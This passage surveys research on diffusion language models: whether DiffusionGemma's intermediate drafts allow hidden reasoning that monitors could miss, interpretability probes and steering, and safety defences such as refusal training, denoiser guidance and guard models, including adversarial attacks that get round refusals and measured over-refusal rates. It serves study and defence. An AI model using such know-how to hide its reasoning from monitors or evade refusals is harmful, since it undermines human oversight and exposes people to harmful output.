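An independent follow-up two months later examined whether the model uses its vectors for hidden reasoning. The researchers repeated the experiment in which strict cuts to the vectors had reduced performance, and found that the model often repeated the same token until it ran out of space. They then used a sampler that allowed 96 steps instead of 48, chose tokens with more randomness and accepted fewer of them at a time. This prevented most of the repetition, and the model performed well even when each vector contained only the most likely token.

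The original loss was therefore mostly a side effect of the sampler, and the vectors matter less than it had suggested. But the gentler sampler also gives the model twice as many drafts to work through a problem. The experiment shows that the model can do without the less likely candidates when it has more drafts, but it may still use them at its normal speed.

The researchers next looked for tasks in which those candidates do matter. They asked the model to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. Partway through generation, they raised the probability of H in the first position but kept it below that of G. One step later, the model's second letter had changed from J to K, the right answer for H. When they raised the probabilities of several letters at once, the probabilities of all the corresponding answers rose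 together more often than chance would explain.

This is a simple form of parallel reasoning, and the reason it works may be equally simple. If a linear function A shifts one letter's vector, then it also shifts a mixture:

A(½u + ½v) = ½Au + ½Av

where u and v are the vectors of two letters. The model can then process several candidates for the price of one. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three or to take an absolute value, and they could not easily find other tasks where it occurred. The candidates also remained ordinary letters, which an observer with access to the probabilities could read.

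That experiment depended on outside interference. To test whether the model uses less likely candidates on its own, the researchers asked it for a word-level palindrome. For the first few steps the draft was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", but "All for one and one for all" gained probability and eventually replaced it. Repeatedly deleting the second phrase's probability could prevent the switch. The switch would have looked sudden to an overseer reading only the most likely words, but the full probabilities showed the second phrase rising beforehand.

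#### Answers that come before their reasons

The follow-up also tested whether the model's written reasoning affects its answers. The researchers replaced part of the reasoning in a canvas with random tokens, kept them fixed at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. They used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic and multi-step problems.

On easy problems, the model fixed its answer early, before the reasoning had settled, and scrambling the reasoning had little effect on the answer. On harder problems, the answer came after the reasoning, and scrambling the reasoning changed it more often. This fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues that models need their written reasoning for hard tasks but not for easy ones. It also means the explanation given with an answer to an easy problem may be a justification the model added afterwards,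 and readers can't tell this from the finished text.

Autoregressive models do the same. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model determined it before writing its reasoning. These models still write the answer last, so researchers have to look for it in the activations or test whether it changes when they remove or replace the reasoning. In a diffusion model, an observer who keeps the drafts can see directly when the answer stopped changing. With its drafts, DiffusionGemma could therefore be easier to check on this point than an autoregressive model, although its output alone is no more informative.

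### How far the results extend

The audit and the follow-up contradict the strongest version of the 2025 prediction, because DiffusionGemma has a chain of thought that a monitor can use. Much of the reason may be that Google converted it from Gemma 4, which had already learned to reason in ordinary text. Probes and steering directions that researchers fit to Gemma 4 also largely work on DiffusionGemma, which suggests that the conversion left much of the original model in place. A diffusion model that learned to reason from scratch might organise its intermediate states differently.

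The vectors' design also makes them unusually readable. Each one starts as an average of token embeddings, so it stays close to directions that represent words. Engels and colleagues warn that a model that passed other kinds of vector between steps could be far more opaque. Their experiment would not transfer directly to such a model, since there might be no list of likely tokens to cut.

The canvas is also short. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model with reasoning switched on writes an average of 6,445 tokens per AIME 2026 problem, or about 25 canvases. Each canvas becomes fixed text before the next one begins, so an argument of that length has to pass through readable text about 25 times. This is why the commenter called diffusion models autoregressive in practice. The monitorability tests all ran over many canvases, and nobody has tested whether reasoning that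 fits into one canvas is equally easy to monitor. A future model with an 8,000-token canvas could develop the whole argument out of order and erase wrong turns, like the 9 in the square-number problem, from any part of it.

Engels and colleagues think that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes alone could also make the intermediate states much harder to read. DiffusionGemma's transparency survived a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers. But that stage may have made the states easier to read, because it also trained the model to become confident in fewer steps. The more confident a prediction is, the closer its vector comes to the embedding of a single word.

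Monitoring the drafts would take a lot of compute. For a canvas that takes 12 steps, the top 8 tokens at every position add up to 24,576 tokens, or 96 times the length of the finished text. Showing a monitor only the most likely token would reduce this to 3,072, but it would hide the rise of the second palindrome. Engels and colleagues did not test such a monitor, but they suggest testing whether access to the intermediate tokens helps. If it does, diffusion models could be easier to monitor than autoregressive ones.

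They also propose training a version of DiffusionGemma to plan during the denoising steps and keep the plan out of its answer. Researchers could then test monitors on a model known to have a hidden plan, which neither study has done. Engels and colleagues want developers to do similar audits whenever a new architecture moves more of its computation into vectors.

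## Finding and steering internal features in diffusion language models

Google DeepMind's audit mainly examined what DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next. Other researchers have studied the activations inside each step, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features.

### Splitting activations into features

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than an activation vector has numbers. It can do so if each concept corresponds to a direction and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

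f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D f + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of the matrix W_D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Suppose x is (3, 4). Features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct it with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it with a strength of 5, so it gives a lower training loss. The Top-K version enforces sparsity more directly by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

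A masked diffusion model recomputes every position's activations at each step. While a position is masked, its activations reflect the model's prediction of the missing word. After the sampler fills the position, they represent a known word whose surrounding text is still changing.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, therefore trained one kind of autoencoder on masked positions and another on visible ones. They varied the share of masked tokens at random, so the training data covered every level of masking. But they masked real text, whereas during generation the model produces the visible words itself, usually starting with those it is most confident about, so the activations may differ somewhat from those used in training.

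They trained autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, and matching ones on two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and learned from 150 million tokens. Dream and Qwen2.5 are the closest pair, because Dream's developers built it from Qwen2.5.

### What happened to the loss

To check an autoencoder, researchers replace a layer's activations with its reconstructions and let the model continue. In autoregressive models, this usually raises the loss. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the replacement sometimes lowered the loss, and in Dream this happened when the autoencoder kept few features.

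This drop in loss isn't evidence that the features are faithful, although Wang and colleagues present it as a favourable result. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, and the drop generally shrank towards zero as they allowed more features. The autoencoder was therefore changing the model's computation in a way that happened to help, perhaps by removing noise, which may reveal something about diffusion models.

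Their measure of reconstruction accuracy is also generous, because it compares the squared error with the total size of the activations instead of their variation. If an activation is 9 half the time and 11 the other half, an autoencoder that always outputs 10 has a squared error of 1, compared with an average squared activation of 101. It would score 99% without distinguishing 9 from 11.

GPT-4o mini named each feature by describing the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. It classified 13 of 14 passages correctly for a feature that responds to the Internet of Things, but only 4 of 14 for one that supposedly responds to the letter "e". It classified 10 of 14 correctly for a feature for single-letter variables in formulas, but only 4 of those 14 passages activated the feature, so predicting that none would activate it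 would have scored just as well.

### Steering at every step

Wang and colleagues steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations at every denoising step, at all positions in Dream and only at masked positions in LLaDA. The models continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that" for 30 tokens, which the diffusion models generated in 30 steps. The overall score is the gain in how strongly the text expresses the concept, plus 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity, so it falls if steering makes the text less fluent. The table shows the results for Dream and Qwen2.5 with 80 active features.

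| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen2.5 | Concept gain, Dream (masked / visible) | Overall, Qwen2.5 | Overall, Dream (masked / visible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 / 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 / 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 / 0.38 |

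In the first four layers tested, steering changed the content of the two models' output by similar amounts. Dream's better overall scores in layers 1 to 10 come from smaller losses of fluency. Dream has a clear advantage in concept gain only in the deepest layer, where steering barely works on Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues say the diffusion models' scores in deep layers are typically 2 to 10 times as high, but at layer 23 Dream's better score is only 1.6 times Qwen2.5's.

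The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers added the direction at every position in each of Dream's 30 passes, but in a single left-to-right pass for Qwen2.5. However, later steps can weaken the steering effect even when the program keeps adding the direction. In one example, the researchers steered Dream with a feature for upper and lower limits. With 10 steps, the text used such terms repeatedly, with 30 it mentioned each once, and with 50 it only touched on an upper limit.

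### Features and the order of decoding

The order in which Dream fills positions greatly affects its accuracy. On 800 GSM8K problems, filling one token per step, it solved 8% in random order, 59% when it started with the lowest-entropy positions, and 56% when it started with those where the best token was furthest ahead of the second best.

Wang and colleagues compared the strongest features at each position from one step to the next. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets, so two sets of ten with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. With a random order, the features changed little throughout. With the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed a lot at first and then settled. Features in the deep layers kept changing even after the sampler had fixed the token.

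They suggest that such patterns could help in designing better decoding orders. The evidence comes from three orders, two of which behave almost alike, and the changes could result from writing a coherent solution rather than cause it. The strongest feature at each position was largely stable under all three orders, so the orders differ mainly in weaker features. Still, a word's features may change between when it first appears and the end of generation, which matters for anyone monitoring the model.

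### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates claims that researchers often conflate. A feature may have an accurate description, or be useful for steering, even if the model itself does not use it.

An intervention can even create the effect it seems to reveal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the edited direction combined a part that varied with the concept but had no influence on the output with a normally inactive part that could influence it. The edit connected the two, so the answer changed through a pathway the model had not been using.

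Baselines are another problem. The survey cites work in which networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of trained networks. It also cites a test of controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B replies in. A direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the autoencoder.

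DLM-Scope compares feature steering in diffusion models with feature steering in autoregressive ones. It doesn't test a simple averaged direction in Dream or LLaDA, so it doesn't show whether the autoencoder was needed. Reconstruction errors, a common problem, can't explain its steering results, because the researchers added the feature's direction to the original activation rather than to the autoencoder's reconstruction.

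The most serious limitation for oversight may be that a concept can be present even when its feature is inactive. Training can spread a concept across several features, or cause a specialised feature to activate in place of a broader one in some cases. A monitor that tracks a single "deception" feature could miss deception that the model represents elsewhere.

### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

The August 2026 follow-up to Google's audit tested whether tools fitted to Gemma 4 still work on DiffusionGemma. The simplest of these tools is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into the probability that a text has some property. The researchers trained probes for 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, using up to 1,024 examples for most concepts. They measured how often a probe ranked a text with the property above one without it.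 The probes largely kept their accuracy on DiffusionGemma, whether the model used left-to-right or bidirectional attention.

This happened even though the two models' activations differed considerably, especially in later layers. A probe measures only one direction, so the rest of the vector can change without affecting the result. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but a probe that uses only the first number gives the same result for both.

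To steer the model, the researchers computed a direction for each of 11 concepts by subtracting the average activation for negative examples from the average for positive ones. They added the direction in one run and subtracted it in another, and a judge who didn't know which was which picked the text with more of the concept. Directions from Gemma 4, including one for happiness, largely worked on DiffusionGemma too.

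The third tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. It uses the average effect J of a small change at one layer on the final layer:

word scores = W_U · J · x

where W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into token scores. In a poem, for example, the lens can show a rhyme one line before it appears. The researchers counted how often the expected intermediate idea was among the top 20 words, and a lens fitted to one model largely worked on the other. In DiffusionGemma, they sometimes found a number or other operand at a position before the one where it appears in the text. A monitor that reads only the position of interest could miss it.

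DiffusionGemma inherited its directions from Gemma 4, so the transfer is weak evidence that diffusion models in general are easy to interpret. Two networks trained separately could both represent happiness but in different directions, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other even if a new probe would work perfectly there. The autoencoders that Wang and colleagues trained on LLaDA are better evidence that these tools can work on diffusion models, because LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start rather than adapted from an autoregressive model.

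Transfer is still useful, since a company that converts a model may be able to keep its existing monitors. Wang and colleagues found similar transfer when they moved autoencoders from Dream's base model to its instruction-tuned version. The autoencoders worked almost equally well except in the deepest layer tested, where the old autoencoder damaged the model's replies much more than a new one did. The DiffusionGemma tests applied probes to the last token of a text, so they don't show whether a Gemma 4 probe would work on a half-finished canvas full of random tokens.

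### Control through the sampler

Developers can also control a diffusion model without changing its activations, by adjusting the draft between steps. Diffusion-LM, which Li, Thickstun and colleagues introduced in 2022, refines continuous word vectors, so a program can move them gradually towards a desired property. By Bayes' rule, the best direction for a draft x with property c is

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

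The diffusion model supplies the first term, which favours plausible text, and a classifier supplies the second, which favours text with the property. Developers can change the classifier without retraining the language model, but the classifier must be trained to score noisy drafts as well as finished text.

Discrete diffusion models can't make such gradual changes to a token, so guidance changes their probabilities instead:

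p(v | draft, c) ∝ p(v | draft) · p(c | draft with v)^γ

where v is a candidate token and γ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model gives "dreadful" a probability of 0.8 and "superb" 0.2, and the classifier gives the completed review a 5% or 95% chance of being positive. At γ = 1, the probability of "superb" rises to 0.83, and at γ = 2 it rises to 0.99.

Testing every token at every position would take about 67 million classifier evaluations per step for a canvas like DiffusionGemma's. A common shortcut uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the effect of every substitution at once, but the estimate is accurate only if the classifier responds roughly linearly. Developers can also steer the model without a classifier by running it with and without an instruction and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions.

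Guidance doesn't remove the problem of filling several positions independently. Suppose a review ends in "not" or "very" followed by "good" or "bad", with all four combinations equally likely. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and the other two are negative. Either word alone leaves the chance of a positive review at one half, so guidance applied to each position separately changes nothing, and half the results are negative. If the sampler instead fills in "not" first, guidance can then steer the second word to "bad".

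Strong guidance can also cause a sampler that accepts the most certain tokens to fix a word too soon. In the "superb" example, γ = 2 reduces the entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.09. If the sampler ranks tokens by the adjusted probabilities, it can't distinguish the classifier's preference from the model's own confidence.

The same formula works for autoregressive models, with the text so far in place of the draft. The classifier must estimate whether a beginning will lead to a text with the property, which requires the same kind of look-ahead as the value function that Blondel and colleagues analysed. A diffusion draft can also give the classifier information about the ending. A developer can also fix a required phrase in the middle of a diffusion model's draft and let the model write around it, whereas an ordinary autoregressive model can't take later words into account. Exact rules, such as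 the grammar of a data format, are easier to enforce in an autoregressive model, because each choice is final before the model makes the next one.

### Guide Labs and named concepts

The company Guide Labs designs its models from the start so that their predictions pass through named concepts. In *Causal Diffusion Language Models*, Ismail and Adebayo (2025) argue that diffusion suits this design because concepts such as politeness or regret span several words, which a diffusion model can revise together. Their models use bidirectional attention within each block of text and left-to-right attention between blocks.

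They compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. The autoregressive model was the most accurate, followed by causal diffusion and then standard diffusion. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 16% for the autoregressive model, 15% for causal diffusion and 8% for standard diffusion. This supports their choice of diffusion model, but they measured only benchmark accuracy, not whether diffusion makes concepts easier to control.

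Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters in February. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. An automated system first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model learns to predict these labels and splits its final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

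Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts without names, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from k, u and ε. For example, if the token "goal" has a score of 6, a football concept might contribute 3, other named concepts 1, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5.

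The decomposition is exact only because ε is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The split is informative only if the remainder is small and the labels are accurate. Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the prediction assigned to concepts grows with training computation, but this measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 1, unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, the model would score 90%, although only 10% of the prediction would come from concepts people can read.

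A concept's vector can also carry more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that secretly encodes gender. In the forum post *simulus shortform*, simulus objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect. The concepts do directly affect the output, since changing a concept's contribution changes the token scores if the other parts stay fixed. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' meaning. The split also doesn't explain how the layers below come to activate a concept, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

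In an encouraging pilot study, people who saw the words associated with a concept rated the automatic label 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people and 2.72 for similar but wrong labels. The study validated only the names for groups of words in the training data. The company relies on a language model to judge the vectors in the finished model.

Steerling can also estimate how much each word in the prompt mattered. Replacing a word with a mask is a fair test of this in a masked diffusion model, because the model was trained on text with masked words. But Guide Labs' method averages over mixtures of the mask's embedding and the word's. Madsen and colleagues describe these mixtures as states the model was trained on, although masked training uses only whole masks and whole words.

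To steer the model, the program adds a concept's vector to the activations at positions that are still masked. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the effect therefore fades as the text fills in. Suppressing a concept is harder. When the researchers subtracted the vector for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely because their vectors pointed the opposite way. The researchers now lower the scores of only the words that the concept favours.

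Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using this for safety by finding the concepts behind a harmful answer and suppressing them. Its example is a prompt that leads the model to explain how to make explosives. By the standards of Lamsiyah and colleagues, selected examples are weak evidence of control. Stronger evidence would come from trying to get around the suppression, measuring its side effects on harmless requests, and comparing it with steering along a simple averaged direction.

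The concept module does not require diffusion. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) also applied it to next-token prediction in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Madsen and colleagues trained both kinds of model with increasing amounts of computation. In both, the performance lost by adding the module did not grow with scale, and the researchers' interpretability measures improved. Developers who want named concepts could therefore add them to an autoregressive model, but they would lose the trained mask that helps trace the influence of individual words in Steerling.

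## Training diffusion models to refuse harmful requests

Guide Labs proposes suppressing harmful concepts while a model generates text, but developers more often rely on refusal training. How well refusal training works depends on the order in which the model generates the parts of its reply.

### Shallow refusals

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that refusal training changes an autoregressive model mainly in the first few tokens of its reply, which they called shallow alignment. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", its ordinary knowledge of language is usually enough to complete the refusal, so training does little to change the later predictions. This leaves the later part of the reply with almost no protection of its own.

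A diffusion model can choose the token at any position first, and some models can change that token later, so refusal has to hold at every position and every denoising step.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how long the effect of safety training lasts in LLaDA. They took harmful replies to 150 requests, revealed them one token at a time, and compared the predictions of the instruction-tuned model, p, with those of the base model, q:

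D = Σ p(v) · log[ p(v) / q(v) ]

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. If only two words are possible, and the tuned model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 2.5 bits. It was high in the first steps and then fell quickly, whether the model filled in words from left to right, in order of confidence or in random order. The divergence would fall somewhat for any two models, because the last missing words in a text are easy to predict. Still, the pattern suggests that safety training has little effect once a draft is partly harmful.

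Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined position and timing separately in *Beyond Token Positions*. They placed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in a blank 128-token reply, then let base models fill in the rest. The table shows how often Llama Guard 3, a text-safety model, classified the result as harmful.

| Where the refusal starts | LLaDA base (%) | Dream base (%) |
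|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| At the beginning | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 12.5% of the way through | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| 25% | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| 75% | 41.9 | 60.4 |

A refusal three-quarters of the way through LLaDA's reply still halved the rate of harmful output. In an autoregressive model, a refusal at that point would come too late to affect the text before it. Dream depends more than LLaDA on the opening of the reply, possibly because its developers converted it from an autoregressive model.

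The researchers made the sampler keep a single refusal word that the model already favoured. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but doing it after step 8 made little difference. Part of this decline could come from having fewer chances to intervene, because fewer drafts may still favour a refusal word by then.

Many harmful replies came close to being refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's harmful replies, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4.1% of them. These predictions lasted an average of 7.4 consecutive steps in harmful replies and 21.3 in safe ones. The result for Dream is less reliable because its list of refusal words includes "really" and "information", which are common in other text.

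Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore changed the sampler to keep refusal words before their probabilities fall. In the early steps, it adds up the probabilities of all refusal words at each position near the start of the reply. If the total stays above a threshold for three steps, and above the total for words such as "sure" and "certainly", the sampler fixes the most likely refusal word at that position. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this reduced harmful replies from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% for Dream.

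The method needs no retraining or extra passes through the network, and accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point. But those tests contain no harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they can't measure whether the model refuses too often. The method also depends on the model already leaning towards a refusal.

### Refusing from any draft

A2D instead trains the model to stop writing a harmful reply, however much of it is already written. As in LLaDA's ordinary training, A2D masks a random share of the words in a reply. The model is trained to fill every masked position with the end-of-text marker if the reply is harmful, and with the original words if it is safe. Because the masked share varies, the training covers every stage of generation.

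LLaDA already uses the end marker as padding, so it can learn to use the marker as a refusal signal without losing much general ability. When Jeung and colleagues used the word "the" as the signal instead, the model scored 55.7 on MMLU, compared with 63.2 for the end marker.

They trained three models on 30,000 examples, then tested each with direct requests and with four types of adversarial input designed to get round refusals. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced harmful output.

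| Model | Direct requests, original | Direct requests, A2D | All five tests, original | All five, ordinary refusal training | All five, A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 | 2.1 | 60.2 | 51.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 9.1 |
| Dream | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 2.8 |

Ordinary refusal training reduced LLaDA's rate on direct requests to 5.0% but barely improved its average over all five tests, as one would expect if the training affects only the start of generation. A2D worked under every decoding order the researchers tried, though not equally well. On one adversarial test, LLaDA's rate with A2D was 22.5% when it wrote from left to right, 8.8% when it wrote from right to left, and 12.5% when it kept its most confident predictions first. Without A2D, all three rates were above 70%.

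The training did little harm to the models' abilities. LLaDA's average on mathematics and science fell from 41.4 to 40.6, and its coding average rose from 32.6 to 35.0. The evidence on needless refusals is mixed. The models refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set of prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. But on 70 long prompts of this kind, LLaDA answered 47.1%, down from 55.7%, while LLaDA 1.5 answered 54.3%, up from 45.7%.

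A2D can also save time. If the probability of the end marker at the first blank position exceeds 0.9 after one step, the program can stop immediately. This made refusals six times as fast, but the program refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast, with somewhat more needless refusals. However, the user gets a blank or truncated reply with no explanation.

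Jeung and colleagues had to apply A2D to finished models because, they report, the developers of LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream have not released their alignment pipelines. The results therefore don't show how well A2D would work as part of a model's original safety training.

### Steering the draft away from unsafe text

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, leave the model unchanged and adjust its predictions during generation. Their method resembles classifier guidance but uses a collection of 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts instead of a classifier. The program compares the draft with these texts and gives more weight to those that resemble it. It then calculates u(v), the weighted share of the texts that have token v at a given position, and adjusts the model's probability p(v):

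p_new(v) ∝ p(v) · [ p(v) / u(v) ]^β

Suppose the model gives an unsafe word a probability of 0.6 and a safe one 0.4, while the probabilities based on the unsafe texts are 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the correction lowers the unsafe word's probability to 0.38. The strength β grows as the draft becomes more similar to the unsafe texts. The program applies the correction only in the early steps, because applying it for longer can damage the text.

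The theorem gives the exact correction for avoiding all unsafe text, but it assumes a perfect model and a complete set of unsafe examples. Yusuf, Jiang and Park say the practical version is an approximation and not a safety certificate. The practical version also compares texts position by position, so it could miss a harmful phrase that appears one word earlier or later than it does in the examples.

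When models continued toxic passages, the denoiser reduced unsafe output from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA's base model. MDLM's replies to harmless prompts remained about as similar to reference texts as before. The method also matched the safety of a technique that develops eight drafts in parallel, and took about 1/29 of the time. Results against adversarial inputs varied. LLaDA 1.5's rate of unsafe output fell from 43.6% to 29.0% in one test but only from 64.3% to 62.8% in another.

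The effect on refusals is harder to interpret. On one set of adversarial prompts, adding the denoiser cut LLaDA's refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6%, but the rate of harmful output barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. We can't tell from these rates whether the replies that replaced refusals were useful and safe, or evasive or incoherent.

#### Choosing which words to revise

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee and Han, 2026) describes a method that pushes the model's activations at masked positions towards a direction associated with safe replies, and pushes harder when the draft looks more harmful. A detector then checks the first block of the reply. If it finds a problem, the method masks the block again, along with some of the prompt, and regenerates the reply.

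Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, combine this idea with the safety-aware denoiser in a method called SADDER. For each position they calculate

s = (h − m) · v

where h is the position's activation, m is the midpoint between the average activations for harmful and safe replies, and v is the direction from safe to harmful. They correct a word's probabilities only if s is positive. In one dimension, if safe replies average 2 and harmful ones 6, the midpoint is 4. The program would correct a word with an activation of 5 and leave one with an activation of 3 alone.

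The table compares these methods on LLaDA's base model, which wrote 32-token continuations of toxic passages. Perplexity was measured with GPT-2 large, and lower values suggest better fluency. The warm-up version corrects every masked position for the first eight steps, then corrects only selected positions. Best of eight generates eight complete continuations and picks the one that a scoring model rates highest.

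| Method | Unsafe output (%) | Perplexity, harmful prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Passes per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6 | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| Safety-aware denoiser | 32.4 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4 | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 32 |
| Activation steering and remasking (adapted) | 22.4 | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| Best of eight | 19.0 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

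SADDER is safer than the original denoiser here and does less damage to harmless text. Generating eight replies and choosing one is even safer and preserves fluency, but it takes eight times the computation. That method also works with autoregressive models, so a developer with enough compute doesn't need a technique designed for diffusion. On Dream, the original denoiser was safer than either version of SADDER.

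In a masked model, the correction has to be applied to a word before the sampler keeps it. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues therefore also tested two models that, like DiffusionGemma, can change any word at any step. On UDLM, SADDER reduced unsafe output from 68.5% to 45.9%, slightly lower than the 47.4% with the original denoiser. On Duo, the original denoiser was safer, but SADDER's harmless replies stayed closer to reference texts. UDLM and Duo are both research models, and the experiments did not include DiffusionGemma.

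SADDER with warm-up cut the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the instruction-tuned version of Dream refused from 55.5% to 17.9%. However, the rate of harmful replies to the test's dangerous questions rose from 0% to 6.9%.

Different judges can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a defence works. When Yusuf, Shin and colleagues tested DiffuGuard, another method that regenerates suspect text, on Dream, HarmBench's classifier classified 33.3% of the replies as successful attacks, while Llama Guard flagged 84.0% of the same replies as unsafe. The replies had a perplexity of 537, compared with 11.4 without the defence. The judges may have disagreed because the text was too garbled to carry out the request but still contained harmful language. A low attack success rate from one judge is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, especially if the replies have become unreadable.

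### Whether refinement makes a model safer

Some researchers think that diffusion models are safer even without these defences. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA 1.5 with an adversarial attack designed for autoregressive models. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% for Llama 3 8B. LLaDA's early predictions sometimes began with agreement, but later steps often replaced it with a refusal.

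They suggest that each denoising step reduces the remaining risk. If D is the probability of an unsafe result and every step multiplies it by at most α, then after t steps

D_final ≤ D_start · αᵗ

With α = 0.9, 20 steps would leave at most 12% of the original risk. He and colleagues assume this reduction rather than prove it. To support it, they sampled replies at each step and found that the share without any safety-related phrase declined. That measure would count a reply as safe even if it apologised and then gave the harmful answer.

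The comparison with Llama controls for the order of generation, because the researchers made LLaDA 1.5 write from left to right. But the figure for Llama comes from a different paper, and the two models had different training data and safety training, either of which could explain the gap.

Another explanation, from Yusuf, Jiang and Park, is that early tests were poorly suited to diffusion models and made them look safer than they were. Wang, Shi and colleagues found fading signals that also count against a general safety benefit, because they show that refinement can turn a refusal into a harmful answer as well as the reverse. He and colleagues themselves found that some inputs defeat the protection, including in Google's Gemini Diffusion.

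Running DiffusionGemma's weights both by diffusion and from left to right would be a fairer test. If diffusion still produced less harmful text on the same requests, differences in training could not explain it.

### Diffusion models as guards

A diffusion model can also check the requests and replies of another model. Most guard models read a text and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turn the question round in LLaDA-Guard, which measures how well each label predicts the text:

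s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The program masks 15% of the text and measures how well the model restores the missing words when given each label. It repeats this with three random masks and averages the results. If the log-probabilities are −40 for "unsafe" and −42 for "safe", s is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the text is unsafe.

Lek and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on 40,000 examples and compared it with existing guards on six datasets. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The last column shows how often each guard accepted harmless prompts that look dangerous, taken from a seventh dataset.

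| Guard | Average F1 | Harmless prompts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 94.8 |

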